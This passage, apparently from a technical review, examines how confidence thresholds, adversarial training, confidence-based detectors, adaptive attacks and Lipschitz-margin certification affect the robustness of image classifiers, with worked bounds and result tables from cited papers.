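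Wu, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training restores the difference. Let ρ be the highest cross-entropy loss that an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over inputs. Adversarial training tries to make ρ small. If a wrong class has a probability of at least p, the correct class has at most 1 − p, and the loss is at least −log(1 − p). The share q of inputs on which an attacker can achieve this therefore satisfies

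q ≤ ρ / (−log(1 − p)).

If q were any larger, these inputs alone would raise the average loss above ρ. The table shows the resulting limits for two values of ρ.

| Confidence in the wrong class, p | Limit on q, ρ = 0.3 | Limit on q, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | none |
| 90% | 13% | 87% |
| 99% | 6.5% | 43% |
| 99.9% | 4.3% | 29% |

With ρ = 0.3, the network may still make a wrong but unconfident prediction near almost half of the inputs. A threshold of 0.99 would leave at most 6.5 per cent of inputs vulnerable. The protection depends on the shape of the loss as well as its size, because cross-entropy grows without limit as an error becomes more confident and squared error does not. Wu and colleagues show that the corresponding bound for squared error is ρ/p², which never falls below ρ however high the threshold.

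The bound applies to the worst loss on new inputs, but training can only reduce the loss on the training images against the attack it uses. If the network overfits or the training attack is weak, the true ρ may be much larger than the measured one. The second column of limits shows how weak the guarantee is in that case.

Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the correct answer instead of refusing. Their method searches within a distance ξ of the input for a point the model classifies with high confidence, favoring closer points, and returns that point's label. Suppose the model makes no confident wrong predictions within δ of the original image, and the attacker can move the image by at most η. If η + ξ ≤ δ, the search cannot reach a confident wrong prediction. It must also be able to reach a confident correct one, such as the original image, which is within range if ξ ≥ η.

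They tested both ideas on an existing adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They modified the Carlini and Wagner attack and projected gradient descent to produce confident errors. For small L∞ budgets, confidence separated right from wrong predictions well and improved robustness. For budgets near 0.03 (about eight brightness steps), it no longer did. They concluded that adversarial training itself would have to change to withstand larger perturbations.

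Later results support both parts of this finding. Grabinski and colleagues measured lower overconfidence, as expected from the argument. They also found that activation functions and pooling layers strongly affect confidence, so the training method is only part of the explanation. Sournac and colleagues found confident wrong answers at 8/255, which is consistent with the failure at larger budgets.

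### Training a network to lose confidence

In adversarial training, a network learns to give confident, correct answers at every point within the budget, but it has no training target beyond the budget. Stutz and colleagues suggest that this is why adversarial examples often appear just outside it. Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains the network to lower its confidence as an image moves in an adversarial direction. They hoped that confidence would stay low further out, including for kinds of change not used in training.

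Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the change δ within the L∞ budget ε that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network must then predict a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes, in which the correct label has weight

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^10.

The exponent of 10 makes the required confidence fall quickly as the change grows. With ten classes, the classifier should give the correct class 91 per cent confidence when the change uses a hundredth of the budget, 41 per cent at a tenth and 10.1 per cent at half. At the full budget, it should give every class 10 per cent.

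CCAT can also avoid a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Suppose there are only two possible images, which lie within ε of each other and belong to different classes, and one accounts for 70 per cent of the data. Adversarial training pushes the network to give both labels with confidence at both points, so the best it can do is give the more common label everywhere, for an error of 30 per cent. CCAT pushes the network only towards equal probabilities at the neighbouring image, so the clean examples determine the label at each point and the error is zero.

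To test CCAT, Stutz and colleagues used an attack that tries to get past the threshold by maximising the highest wrong-class probability. The attack uses backtracking, which keeps each step only if it raises that probability and otherwise reduces the step size. Without backtracking and momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), the probability oscillated and ended lower. They ran the attack for up to 1,000 iterations, although 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training, and started from both the original image and random points. They also ran other attacks, some of them black-box, and kept the most confident error found for each image.

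The table gives their thresholded robust error, with τ set so that each network rejects at most 1 per cent of the clean images it classifies correctly. The adversarially trained and CCAT networks were all trained against L∞ changes only, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and attack budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
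| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| MNIST, L2 3 | 100% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN, L∞ 0.03 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L∞ 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, L2 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT generalised far better to L2 attacks on all three datasets. Against the L∞ attacks used in training, it was better only on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 doubling the attack budget defeated it almost completely. TRADES, a competing form of adversarial training, had an error of 43.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 at the training budget, but it used a network with 46.1 million weights, compared with 4.3 million for CCAT.

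CCAT was also more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, 6.7 per cent of its accepted answers were wrong, compared with 15.5 per cent for adversarial training and 7.4 per cent for ordinary training. No images that started as random noise passed its confidence threshold, while 75 per cent passed the adversarially trained network's threshold.

The low error rates are only as reliable as the attack search that produced them. On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT reached an error of 23.6 per cent, and keeping the strongest result for each image across seven attacks with 84 starting points raised this to 39.1. For the adversarially trained network, the same procedure raised the error only from 52.1 to 56.0. Stutz and colleagues take the larger increase for CCAT as a sign that it is harder to attack. It also means that the search often missed confident errors, and a larger search might find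 more, so 39.1 per cent is a lower limit on the true error.

The measure also does not count how often an attacker can make CCAT refuse to answer. On SVHN, CCAT refused when its confidence was below about 0.6. If the network followed its training target exactly, its confidence would fall below that threshold once a change in an adversarial direction reached 6 per cent of the budget, less than half a brightness step per pixel. An adversarially trained network should usually still answer correctly after such a small change.

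### Tramèr's reduction

For the linear classifier described earlier, an operator who set τ so that a clean image only just passed forced the attacker to move the image exactly twice the distance to the decision boundary. Tramèr proved a general result with the same factor of two. Suppose a classifier that may refuse is robust at distance ε on some share of images, meaning that it labels the clean image correctly and, for each version within ε, either labels it correctly or refuses. Then one can construct a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share.

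The new classifier first runs the old one and returns its answer if it gives one. If the old classifier declines to answer, the new one searches within ε/2 of the input for any point that the old one accepts, and returns that point's label. If no such point exists, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the old classifier is robust at ε on an image x, and an attacked version of x is at most ε/2 away. The search around the attacked version must find an accepted point, because x is in the search area and the old classifier accepts it. By the triangle inequality, every point in the search area is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The old classifier never accepts a point that close to x with a wrong label, so any accepted point the search finds has the right label. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

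The method by Wu and colleagues is close to a practical version of this construction. It uses a confidence threshold to decide which points to accept, and it has to rely on an approximate search. Tramèr's proof needs a perfect search, which for a deep network means solving an intractable optimisation problem for every refused input, so the proof does not provide a usable classifier. However, the construction needs no extra training data, and all the extra computation comes after training.

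Tramèr also proved the reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be made robust at ε, on the same share of images, by refusing any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2 of it. The best CIFAR-10 classifier he knew of that used no extra data was robust on about 79 per cent of images at 4/255, so a perfect search for such points would give about 79 per cent at 8/255. The system would also refuse clean images that lie too close to a boundary, so its accuracy on clean images is guaranteed only to be at least 79 per cent.

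Whether the first result counts against refusal as a defence depends on whether unlimited computation would make robust classification easy. If it would, turning a good refusing system into a slow robust classifier would not be surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones, which suggests that the limit is data rather than computation. He admits that the question is still open.

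He used the result to check published claims about 14 systems that detect adversarial examples, most of which rely on signs other than low confidence. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45, where the best result was 30 per cent. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

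The same check applies to CCAT. Its error of 52.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2 means it was robust on a little under 48 per cent of images, once refused clean images also count as failures. This implies a classifier with similar robustness at a distance of 1. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was robust on 66 per cent of images at 0.85 and about 36 per cent at 1.35, so the claim is believable. The MNIST result looks less believable. An error of 0.3 per cent at an L2 distance of 3 implies a classifier that is robust on roughly 99 per cent of images at 1.5, while the best in the comparison was robust on 72 per cent at 2.1. Robustness is easier to achieve at the shorter distance, but a gap this large suggests a better attack would find more high-confidence errors.

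The proof applies to any measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality, which includes all the usual norms. It doesn't apply to stickers or patches if their size is the number of adjacent pixels they cover, because that measure doesn't obey the inequality.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

Attackers can also defeat a threshold without changing any labels, by raising the classifier's confidence in wrong answers or lowering it in right ones. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes such an attack on EfficientNet, an image classifier. In one example, the attacked classifier was more confident when it labelled a pair of binoculars as a tank than when it labelled a tank correctly. With the strongest attack tested, which still made only very small changes to the images, about 20 per cent of the classifier's most confident predictions were wrong.

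Raising the confidence of an existing mistake takes less perturbation than creating a new one, because the image is already on the wrong side of the boundary. In the stop-sign example, an attacker who starts from a correctly classified image has to move it 3.47 units to reach 95 per cent confidence in "speed limit". If the classifier already labels the image "speed limit" with a margin of 0.5, the attacker has to move it only 1.22 units.

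The paper gives the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model most confidently expects to repay. Suppose the model is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants and the lender acts on the 500 most confident predictions. If an attacker moves all 200 mistakes into that half, 40 per cent of those predictions are wrong. A check of the model's overall accuracy would still show 80 per cent.

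An attack can also do damage by lowering a classifier's confidence in its correct answers. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks that make a model's confidence misleading without changing its predicted labels. It compares nine defences and recalibration methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. Expected calibration error was at most about 0.11 before the attack and between 0.14 and 0.61 after it.

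Where the calibration error was large, most of it must have come from lost confidence in correct answers. Overconfidence can add no more to the error than the share of wrong answers, which was at most 0.11 because the networks labelled 89 to 94 per cent of the images correctly. Against a classifier with a confidence threshold, such an attack would mainly cause refusals.

Most evaluations of these classifiers treat refusing an attacked input as harmless. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) makes the same assumption. It studies a learner that receives inputs one at a time, some inserted by an adversary with correct labels, and proves limits on the learner's wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining on an inserted input is not penalized, so the limits apply to a system whose operator loses nothing by refusing attacked inputs.

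*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalises refusals, more heavily when the change to the input is small, since a good classifier should have answered correctly. Its defence combines adversarial training with a test of whether the prediction stays the same under small changes to the input, much like Tramèr's construction of a refusing system from a robust classifier. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the total loss, including the penalty for refusals, by at least 7.3 per cent compared with earlier methods. The reduction held across several penalty settings and for attacks not used in training.

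The newest evidence suggests that refusals can be a large part of the damage. *JevBreak* (2026) reports attacks on seven automated decision systems with a confidence threshold of 0.85, below which a decision would go to a human reviewer. Attacks that failed to steer a decision still lowered confidence below the threshold for 66 to 91 per cent of the confident decisions they targeted. If an evaluation counted only confident wrong answers as failures, all of these would count as successes for the defence, even though each would need human review.

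## Detectors that look for signs other than low confidence

A confidence threshold stops only the attacks that produce low-confidence predictions, so some defences look for other signs of tampering. They may check whether the prediction stays the same under a small disturbance, whether the logits are unusually large, or whether the network's internal features resemble those of its training images. How well such a detector appears to work depends heavily on the classifier's confidence in the examples used to test it.

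### Signs that fade as confidence rises

As the stop-sign case showed, a disturbance that returns an adversarial example near the decision boundary to its original class may not change one that the model misclassifies with more confidence. A detector tuned on examples near the boundary learns to flag predictions that change easily, so it misses the high-confidence ones.

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, measured how abruptly low confidence can fail as a sign of attack. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network and compared clean and attacked images in pairs. The clean image had the higher confidence in 99.5 per cent of pairs with κ = 0, but in almost none with κ = 10. They also tested a density detector, which measures how close an image's internal features lie to those of training images in the predicted class. The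 share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 95.3 to 75.4 per cent, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

*DNNShield* examines defences that introduce small errors into the model, such as by using imprecise arithmetic or storing the weights with fewer bits. These errors are meant to disrupt adversarial examples more than clean images. The paper measures confidence by how many standard deviations the highest logit lies above the mean. The two altered versions of one picture mentioned earlier scored 4.18 and 12. Across many images, most of these defences did fairly well at low and medium confidence, but restored the correct label for fewer than 20 per cent of the most confident examples. Checking only whether the errors changed the label worked better, but still detected fewer than half of the adversarial examples once the confidence score passed 8.

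The table gives detection rates for the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack on two ImageNet networks. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the output changes.

| Network and κ | Feature squeezing | Approximate arithmetic | DNNShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, κ = 10 | 84% | 68% | 91% |
| VGG16, κ = 70 | 6% | 7% | 84% |
| ResNet50, κ = 30 | 89% | 11% | 100% |
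| ResNet50, κ = 140 | 48% | 0% | 89% |

Feature squeezing collapsed even though the researchers retrained it on their own clean and attacked images, so an outdated threshold does not explain the failure. Larger disturbances alone do not solve the problem either. When the researchers injected errors at the highest rate they tried, they detected most adversarial examples but also flagged 80 per cent of clean images.

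DNNShield instead adjusts the disturbance to the confidence of the prediction. It runs the network once as normal, then again with some weights randomly dropped, dropping more if the first prediction was confident. It then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. It classifies the image as clean if the total is very small and as adversarial if it is very large, and does further random runs if it is in between. Confident clean images tolerate more disturbance than unconfident ones, so dropping more weights for them causes few false alarms (6 per cent on both networks).

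### Too confident to be genuine

An attack that pushes an image far past the decision boundary leaves a different sign, unusually high confidence. Projected gradient descent usually runs for all the steps it is given, however confident the classifier already is, and can produce logits larger than those of any clean image. In Pang and colleagues' test with κ = 10, the classifier was more confident on the attacked images than on practically every clean one, so a detector that flagged high confidence would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

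Softmax hides an excessive logit margin, because the computed confidence rounds to 1 at a moderate margin and cannot rise further. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) shows three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. The network classified all three as a radio with 100 per cent confidence, but their logits were vastly different. In attacks on 1,000 images, the average confidence reached 100 per cent after a few steps, while the logits kept rising.

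They therefore set a limit on the logits themselves. For each class, they take the correctly classified training images and find the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of that class's logit. The detector flags a new image x, predicted as class c, if

Z_c(x) > Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁).

The difference in brackets is the interquartile range, and k sets how far above the usual values a logit may go. For example, if a class has quartiles of 12 and 16, k = 3 gives a limit of 28. The logits don't need to follow any particular distribution, and a few extreme training images barely change the limits. Computing the limits takes one pass through the training set.

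With k = 3, the rule wrongly flagged between 0 and 0.07 per cent of clean images, depending on the dataset and network. If the logits were normally distributed, it would flag about one clean image in 850,000. The highest rate, 0.07 per cent, is about one in 1,400, so some networks produce large logits on clean images much more often than a normal distribution would suggest. Ozbulak and colleagues also found the smallest k that gave no false alarms, which ranged from 2.2 to 4.9. They chose these values using both the training and test images, so the absence of false alarms doesn't show how the rule would do on new images.

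To measure the benefit, they searched for the adversarial example with the highest logit in each class and calculated how much of the range from zero to that logit lay above the limit. The average share was 26 per cent on MNIST and up to 89 per cent on ImageNet. They describe this share as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, which assumes that attackers spread their examples evenly across the range. Attackers have no reason to do so. A Carlini and Wagner attack that stops at the margin needed for 99 per cent confidence may stay below the limit every time.

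### A lower and an upper limit

An attacker who faces both a confidence threshold and a logit limit has to make the classifier confident, but not suspiciously so. If T_t is the logit limit for the target class t, the task is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≥ κ and Z_t(x + δ) ≤ T_t.

The first condition restricts the target's lead over its strongest rival, and the second restricts the target's logit. Suppose that T_t is 28, the strongest rival has a logit of 10, and κ is 11.5, which guarantees 99 per cent confidence with 1,000 classes. Any target logit between 21.5 and 28 satisfies both conditions. Lowering the rival's logit widens this range, because the attacker can reach the same margin with a smaller target logit.

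Many clean images of the target class satisfy both conditions, so the two are compatible. The upper limit has no effect on an attack that would have stopped below it anyway. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rule can easily add the limit to the attack, and they recommend the rule only as a first check that takes little computation.

A density check could be harder to satisfy alongside a confidence check, because it restricts all the internal features rather than one logit. Pang and colleagues tried to strengthen the density detector by training the network to give all the wrong classes equal probabilities. This confines the features of clean images to smaller regions, which leaves an attacker less room.

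Pang and colleagues tested this defence with a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack designed to evade density detectors. It adds a penalty that disappears once the altered image's density reaches the median for training images. With κ = 0, nearly all the examples made on ordinary networks reached the median. On the specially trained networks, 77 per cent fell short of it on MNIST and 12 per cent on CIFAR-10. But examples made with κ = 0 do not pass a confidence check, so Pang and colleagues raised κ to 5. Every example then fell short of the median density, on both datasets and with both kinds of training.

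This shows that one attack could not satisfy both conditions, not that no image could. Half of the training images reach the median density by definition, and many of those presumably also have a margin of at least 5. The attack penalises distance but has no fixed perturbation budget, so it could in principle have turned the input into one of these images, although the result would be useless as an adversarial example. The complete failure therefore suggests a problem with the search, which had to balance distance, margin and density in a single sum.

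The median is also too strict a threshold for a practical detector, because it would reject half of the training images. An example with a density at the 30th percentile would fail the test but pass a detector that rejects the lowest 5 per cent. The result is not evidence for the new training method either, because the ordinary networks did just as well at κ = 5.

### Copying the logits of a clean image

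Other detectors check a condition that ordinary attacks are not designed to meet. In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) gave a network a second output layer and paired each class with a different class on that output. If "cat" is paired with "truck", the second output must label an image "truck" when the first labels it "cat". An attack on the first output alone usually breaks the pairing, however confident the prediction. They report detecting up to 98.7 per cent of high-confidence examples, but they mainly considered attackers who did not know the defence's parameters. An attacker who knows them can aim for both labels.

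In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences, some of them detectors, against attackers with full knowledge of the defence. All thirteen had been published at leading machine-learning conferences, and almost all the original papers had already included tests against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues designed a new attack for each defence, and every attack reduced accuracy substantially below what the original paper had claimed.

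One of these defences, by Roth and colleagues, compares the logits of an image before and after adding random noise. For predicted class y and rival class i, let g(x) = Z_y(x) − Z_i(x) be the lead of the predicted class. The detector computes

g(x) − average of g(x + noise),

which is the amount of lead that the noise removes. If this is too large for any rival, the detector rejects the image.

Suppose the detector rejects an image when noise reduces its lead by more than 4. A clean image's lead might fall from 12 to 10, so the image passes. The lead of an adversarial example close to the boundary might fall from 0.1 to −5, because noise easily returns it to another class. An overconfident example's lead might fall from 40 to 25, which keeps the label but exceeds the limit. The detector rejects both examples, so this one test acts as both a lower and an upper limit on the lead.

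Earlier attacks each failed in one of these ways. The Carlini and Wagner attack produced examples too close to the boundary, and projected gradient descent produced examples with too much confidence. Averaging the second attack over random noise made its examples more stable but left them overconfident. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image x_c from another class and minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_c)‖²,

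so that the altered image would have the same logits as the clean one. The attacker doesn't need to know either limit, because the clean image already satisfies both.

Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The logit-matching attack fooled the classifier on every image, and the detector caught 17 per cent of the examples, or 10 per cent when it used ten kinds of noise. It still caught some because two images with the same logits can have different logits once noise is added. Tramèr and colleagues then matched the logits on average over noisy copies of the altered image, and the detection rate fell to zero, lower than the rate for clean images.

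The same idea could work against a density detector if the attacker copied the clean image's internal features instead of its logits. Pang and colleagues did not report such an attack. In the earlier iCub robot experiments, large enough changes to an image made its features indistinguishable from those of the target class.

Another of the thirteen defences rejected images whose predictions changed under noise. It also rejected images that needed too many attack steps to change class, which is a sign of excessive confidence. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed this defence with an attack built specifically for it.

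The attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero. One defence used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. In one of its two versions, accuracy under attack fell from 55 to 37 per cent when the detectors rejected 5 per cent of clean images. In the other version, which added an ordinary classifier, it fell from 30 to 11 per cent. This second version didn't check the classifier's confidence, so the attack made the classifier wrong by only a small margin and used the rest of the allowed perturbation to fool the detector. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly on adversarially trained classifiers, whose logits are harder to control with small changes to the input.

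The tests of DNNShield included an attack based on the same idea. On ResNet50, a version that gave moderate weight to matching a clean image fooled the undefended network every time, and DNNShield failed to detect 16 per cent of the examples. Giving the match ten times more weight raised the undetected share only to about 19 per cent, because the attack now fooled the network on only 31 per cent of images. It also required more than five times the distortion. The attack that completely escaped Roth and colleagues' detector was different, because it combined logit matching with averaging over random noise. The DNNShield attack matched probabilities instead of logits, and the paper describes averaging as a separate approach, which failed to produce successful examples.

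### What consistency adds to confidence

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* revisits detectors based on small disturbances. The researchers altered each image in six mild ways, including a two-degree rotation, slight blurring and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of altered versions that kept the original label with the average change in confidence.

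On clean images, this score was worse on average than softmax confidence at identifying mistakes, for every family of networks tested. For the convolutional networks whose speed they measured, it also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. A short calculation explains why it added so little. A disturbance can change the label only if it moves the two competing logits enough to cancel the margin, so

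margin ≤ √2 · ‖change in logits‖₂.

Among clean images with similar margins, disturbances moved the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images by about the same amount. Measuring consistency therefore added little information beyond the margin. An adversarial attack can break this link between margin and consistency by raising the margin without making the prediction equally stable.

The table compares the two scores on the projected gradient descent attacks described earlier, which did not account for the consistency check. It shows how often each score was higher for a random clean image than for a random attacked one. The last column reverses the confidence score, so that *high* confidence counts as a sign of an attack.

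| L∞ budget | Consistency | Confidence | Confidence, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 82.9% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| 4/255 | 80.0% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| 8/255 | 72.6% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Consistency clearly adds information at the smallest budget but becomes less useful as the budget grows, which agrees with DNNShield's finding that confident examples survive small disturbances. At the two larger budgets, reversed confidence separates the images better than consistency does. That would help only against attackers who push confidence too high, since an attack that stops at a moderate margin would not show this sign.

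The researchers also designed an attack to evade the consistency check. It maximises the loss on the correct label minus λ times a measure of instability. With a budget of 8/255 and λ = 1, it changed the predicted label of 86 per cent of images, and the clean image was more consistent than its attacked version in 67 per cent of pairs. With λ = 5, the attacked images became more consistent than clean ones, but the attack changed the label of only 9 per cent of them. The researchers conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can rarely change the label and keep the image consistent.

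The attack's formula probably explains much of the drop. The instability term rewards agreement between the six altered versions and the current prediction, which is usually still correct when the attack begins. With λ = 5, this reward can outweigh the term pushing the image away from the correct label, so the attack may make the correct prediction more stable. Tramèr and colleagues warn about loss functions that can improve without bringing the attack closer to success, and note that a targeted loss is sometimes easier to write. The attacker could remove the conflict here by choosing one wrong class and raising its margin on the image and all six altered versions together. The researchers did not test stronger objectives of this kind and do not claim that their detector is robust.

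## Proving that confident errors are out of reach

A failed attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail, but a proof can show that no change to the input up to a stated size will succeed. Most such proofs rule out all wrong labels. A proof that rules out only confident wrong labels covers larger changes, because an attacker must change the input more to make the model confident in a wrong label.

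### A limit on how fast the margin can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Let L be an upper bound on this rate for the difference between any two logits. If an attacker moves an image by a distance d, that difference can change by at most L·d.

Suppose a classifier labels a clean image correctly with a margin of m₀, so that every wrong class trails the correct one by at least m₀. A wrong class with a margin of κ leads the correct class by at least κ. It must therefore have gained at least m₀ + κ, which requires

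‖δ‖ ≥ (m₀ + κ) / L.

With m₀ = 4 and L = 6, no change smaller than 0.67 can cause any error, and no change smaller than 1.5 can cause an error with a margin of 5. For a linear classifier with two classes, this limit is exactly the size of the smallest change that succeeds. A deep network's margin may change at a rate much lower than L in most places, so the attacker may need a much larger change than the limit.

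A margin of 5 never gives more than 99.3 per cent confidence, so ruling out that margin also rules out any higher confidence. The defender doesn't need to know how the other logits are spread.

The formula also shows that an attacker with a fixed budget ε cannot give any wrong class a margin above Lε − m₀. In the example, ε = 1 gives a limit of 2, or 88.1 per cent confidence. An attacker may be able to change this image's label, but a system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject the result.

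### Why a large margin is not enough

The guarantee depends on L as much as on m₀. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have any margin at a point, however large, and still change arbitrarily fast beside it. Their example has two logits,

Z₁ = A − n·t and Z₂ = 0,

where t is the distance moved in one chosen direction. At the original image t is 0, so the margin is A, while n sets how fast it falls. With A = 10, the classifier is 99.995 per cent confident in class 1. If n is 1,000, the label changes at a distance of 0.01, and at 0.02 the classifier is just as confident in class 2. Increasing n brings both points closer without changing anything at the original image.

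This is only a linear classifier with very large weights. The proof shows that such classifiers exist. It doesn't show that training tends to produce them, though the paper's experiments offer some indirect evidence that it does. To save computation, Asante and colleagues attacked only some of the images in each training batch and compared ways of choosing them. On CIFAR-10, when they attacked a fifth of the images, choosing by margin gave 31.9 per cent accuracy under attack, about the same as choosing at random. Choosing the images whose logits changed fastest under a harmless alteration, such as a flip or a small shift, gave 38.5 per cent.

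That measured rate of change can't be used as L in a guarantee, because the rate between two nearby points is never higher than the steepest rate in the neighbourhood and may be lower. If the true L is 6 and an evaluator measures 3, the formula gives a safe distance of 3 instead of 1.5.

A guarantee needs an upper limit on L. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives one, but it is usually far too large. If each of ten layers can triple a distance, the product is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, although a real network is unlikely to stretch the same change as much as possible at every layer. With L at 59,049, the safe distance falls from 0.67 to 0.00007.

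The alternative is to build the network from layers that never increase distances, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. Its logit vector never moves further than the image does, so the difference between any two logits changes by at most √2 times the distance the image moves. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that this design lowers accuracy on clean images. They call the numerical limits for ordinary pretrained networks "vacuous".

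### Refusing everything an attack could have produced

The same limit gives a rule for detecting attacks. After a successful attack within ε, the wrong class has a margin of at most Lε − m₀. The operator doesn't know m₀ without the original image, but m₀ can't be negative if the classifier labelled that image correctly. The attacked image's two highest logits therefore differ by at most Lε. An operator who refuses every input with a margin of Lε or less will catch every such attack, whatever method the attacker used.

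*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of this idea, a 2021 design by Leino and colleagues that adds a "reject" class. The network outputs this class when the gap between the scores of the two leading classes falls below a threshold set by the Lipschitz constant.

The system also refuses clean inputs with small margins. With L = 6 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is a margin of 3, so the system accepts the stop-sign photograph, which has a margin of 4, but refuses an untouched photograph with a margin of 2.5. With ε = 1, the threshold rises to 6, and the system refuses the stop sign too. The rule also does not protect against errors when the classifier gets the clean image wrong with a large margin.

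An operator who cares only about attacks on images the system would normally accept can halve the threshold. If the system refuses margins up to Lε/2, every clean image it accepts has a margin m₀ above Lε/2. An attack on that image can reach a margin of at most Lε − m₀, which is below Lε/2, so the system refuses the result. With L = 6 and ε = 1, the threshold is 3 again and the system accepts the stop sign. This is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's proofs. An attacker who can choose the starting image may pick one with a small margin, which the halved threshold doesn't cover.

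### What the rule costs on real networks

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the full rule on SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, using CIFAR-10. Because L is known exactly, the guarantee covers every attack within the budget. The table compares the share of clean images refused by this rule and by a rule based on SortNet's certified distance, within which the network's label provably cannot change. Both rules caught every successful attack.

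| L2 budget | Clean images refused, margin rule | Clean images refused, certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% |

The lower figures need confirming. The certified distance is the margin divided by L, so refusing inputs whose certified distance is below ε is the same as refusing inputs whose margin is below Lε. The two rules should therefore refuse the same images on the same network, and the paper doesn't explain why their figures differ. Halving the threshold would produce a gap of roughly this size at the smaller budgets, but the paper describes the full threshold.

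In both columns, even a small budget leads to many refusals. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.74, well beyond the point at which both rules refuse nearly every input.

For ordinary networks, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replace L with an estimate made separately for each input. The operator runs a ten-step attack on the input z and obtains a second image z′ within ε of it. Let g be the margin, at either image, of the class predicted for z. The estimate L′ is the fall in g divided by ε, and the detector refuses z if

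g(z) + g(z′) ≤ L′ε.

But L′ε is g(z) − g(z′), so the condition reduces to g(z′) ≤ 0. The estimate of L cancels out, and the detector rejects an input exactly when the short attack changes its label. This test is sensible because the original image always lies within ε of the attacked one and has a different label. A perfect search would always find such a point, but a ten-step search may miss it.

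The table gives results for this detector against a standard iterative attack.

| Dataset and network | L2 budget | Attacks caught | Clean images refused | Attacks "certified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 54.8% | 41.9% |
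| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 2.8% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 98.0% | 25.0% | 58.8% |

The certification in the last column is much weaker than the guarantee for SortNet. A caught attack counts as certified if L′ is at least the L needed to satisfy the margin limit for the attacked image and its original. Checking this requires the original image, so an evaluator can do it afterwards but an operator can't do it for a new input.

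A second detector also searches for a nearby point where the predicted class has a larger margin, and uses that point to estimate L. On ViT-B/16 with a budget of 0.1, it caught every attack and refused 3.6 per cent of clean images. Of the attacks, 63 per cent met its condition for certification.

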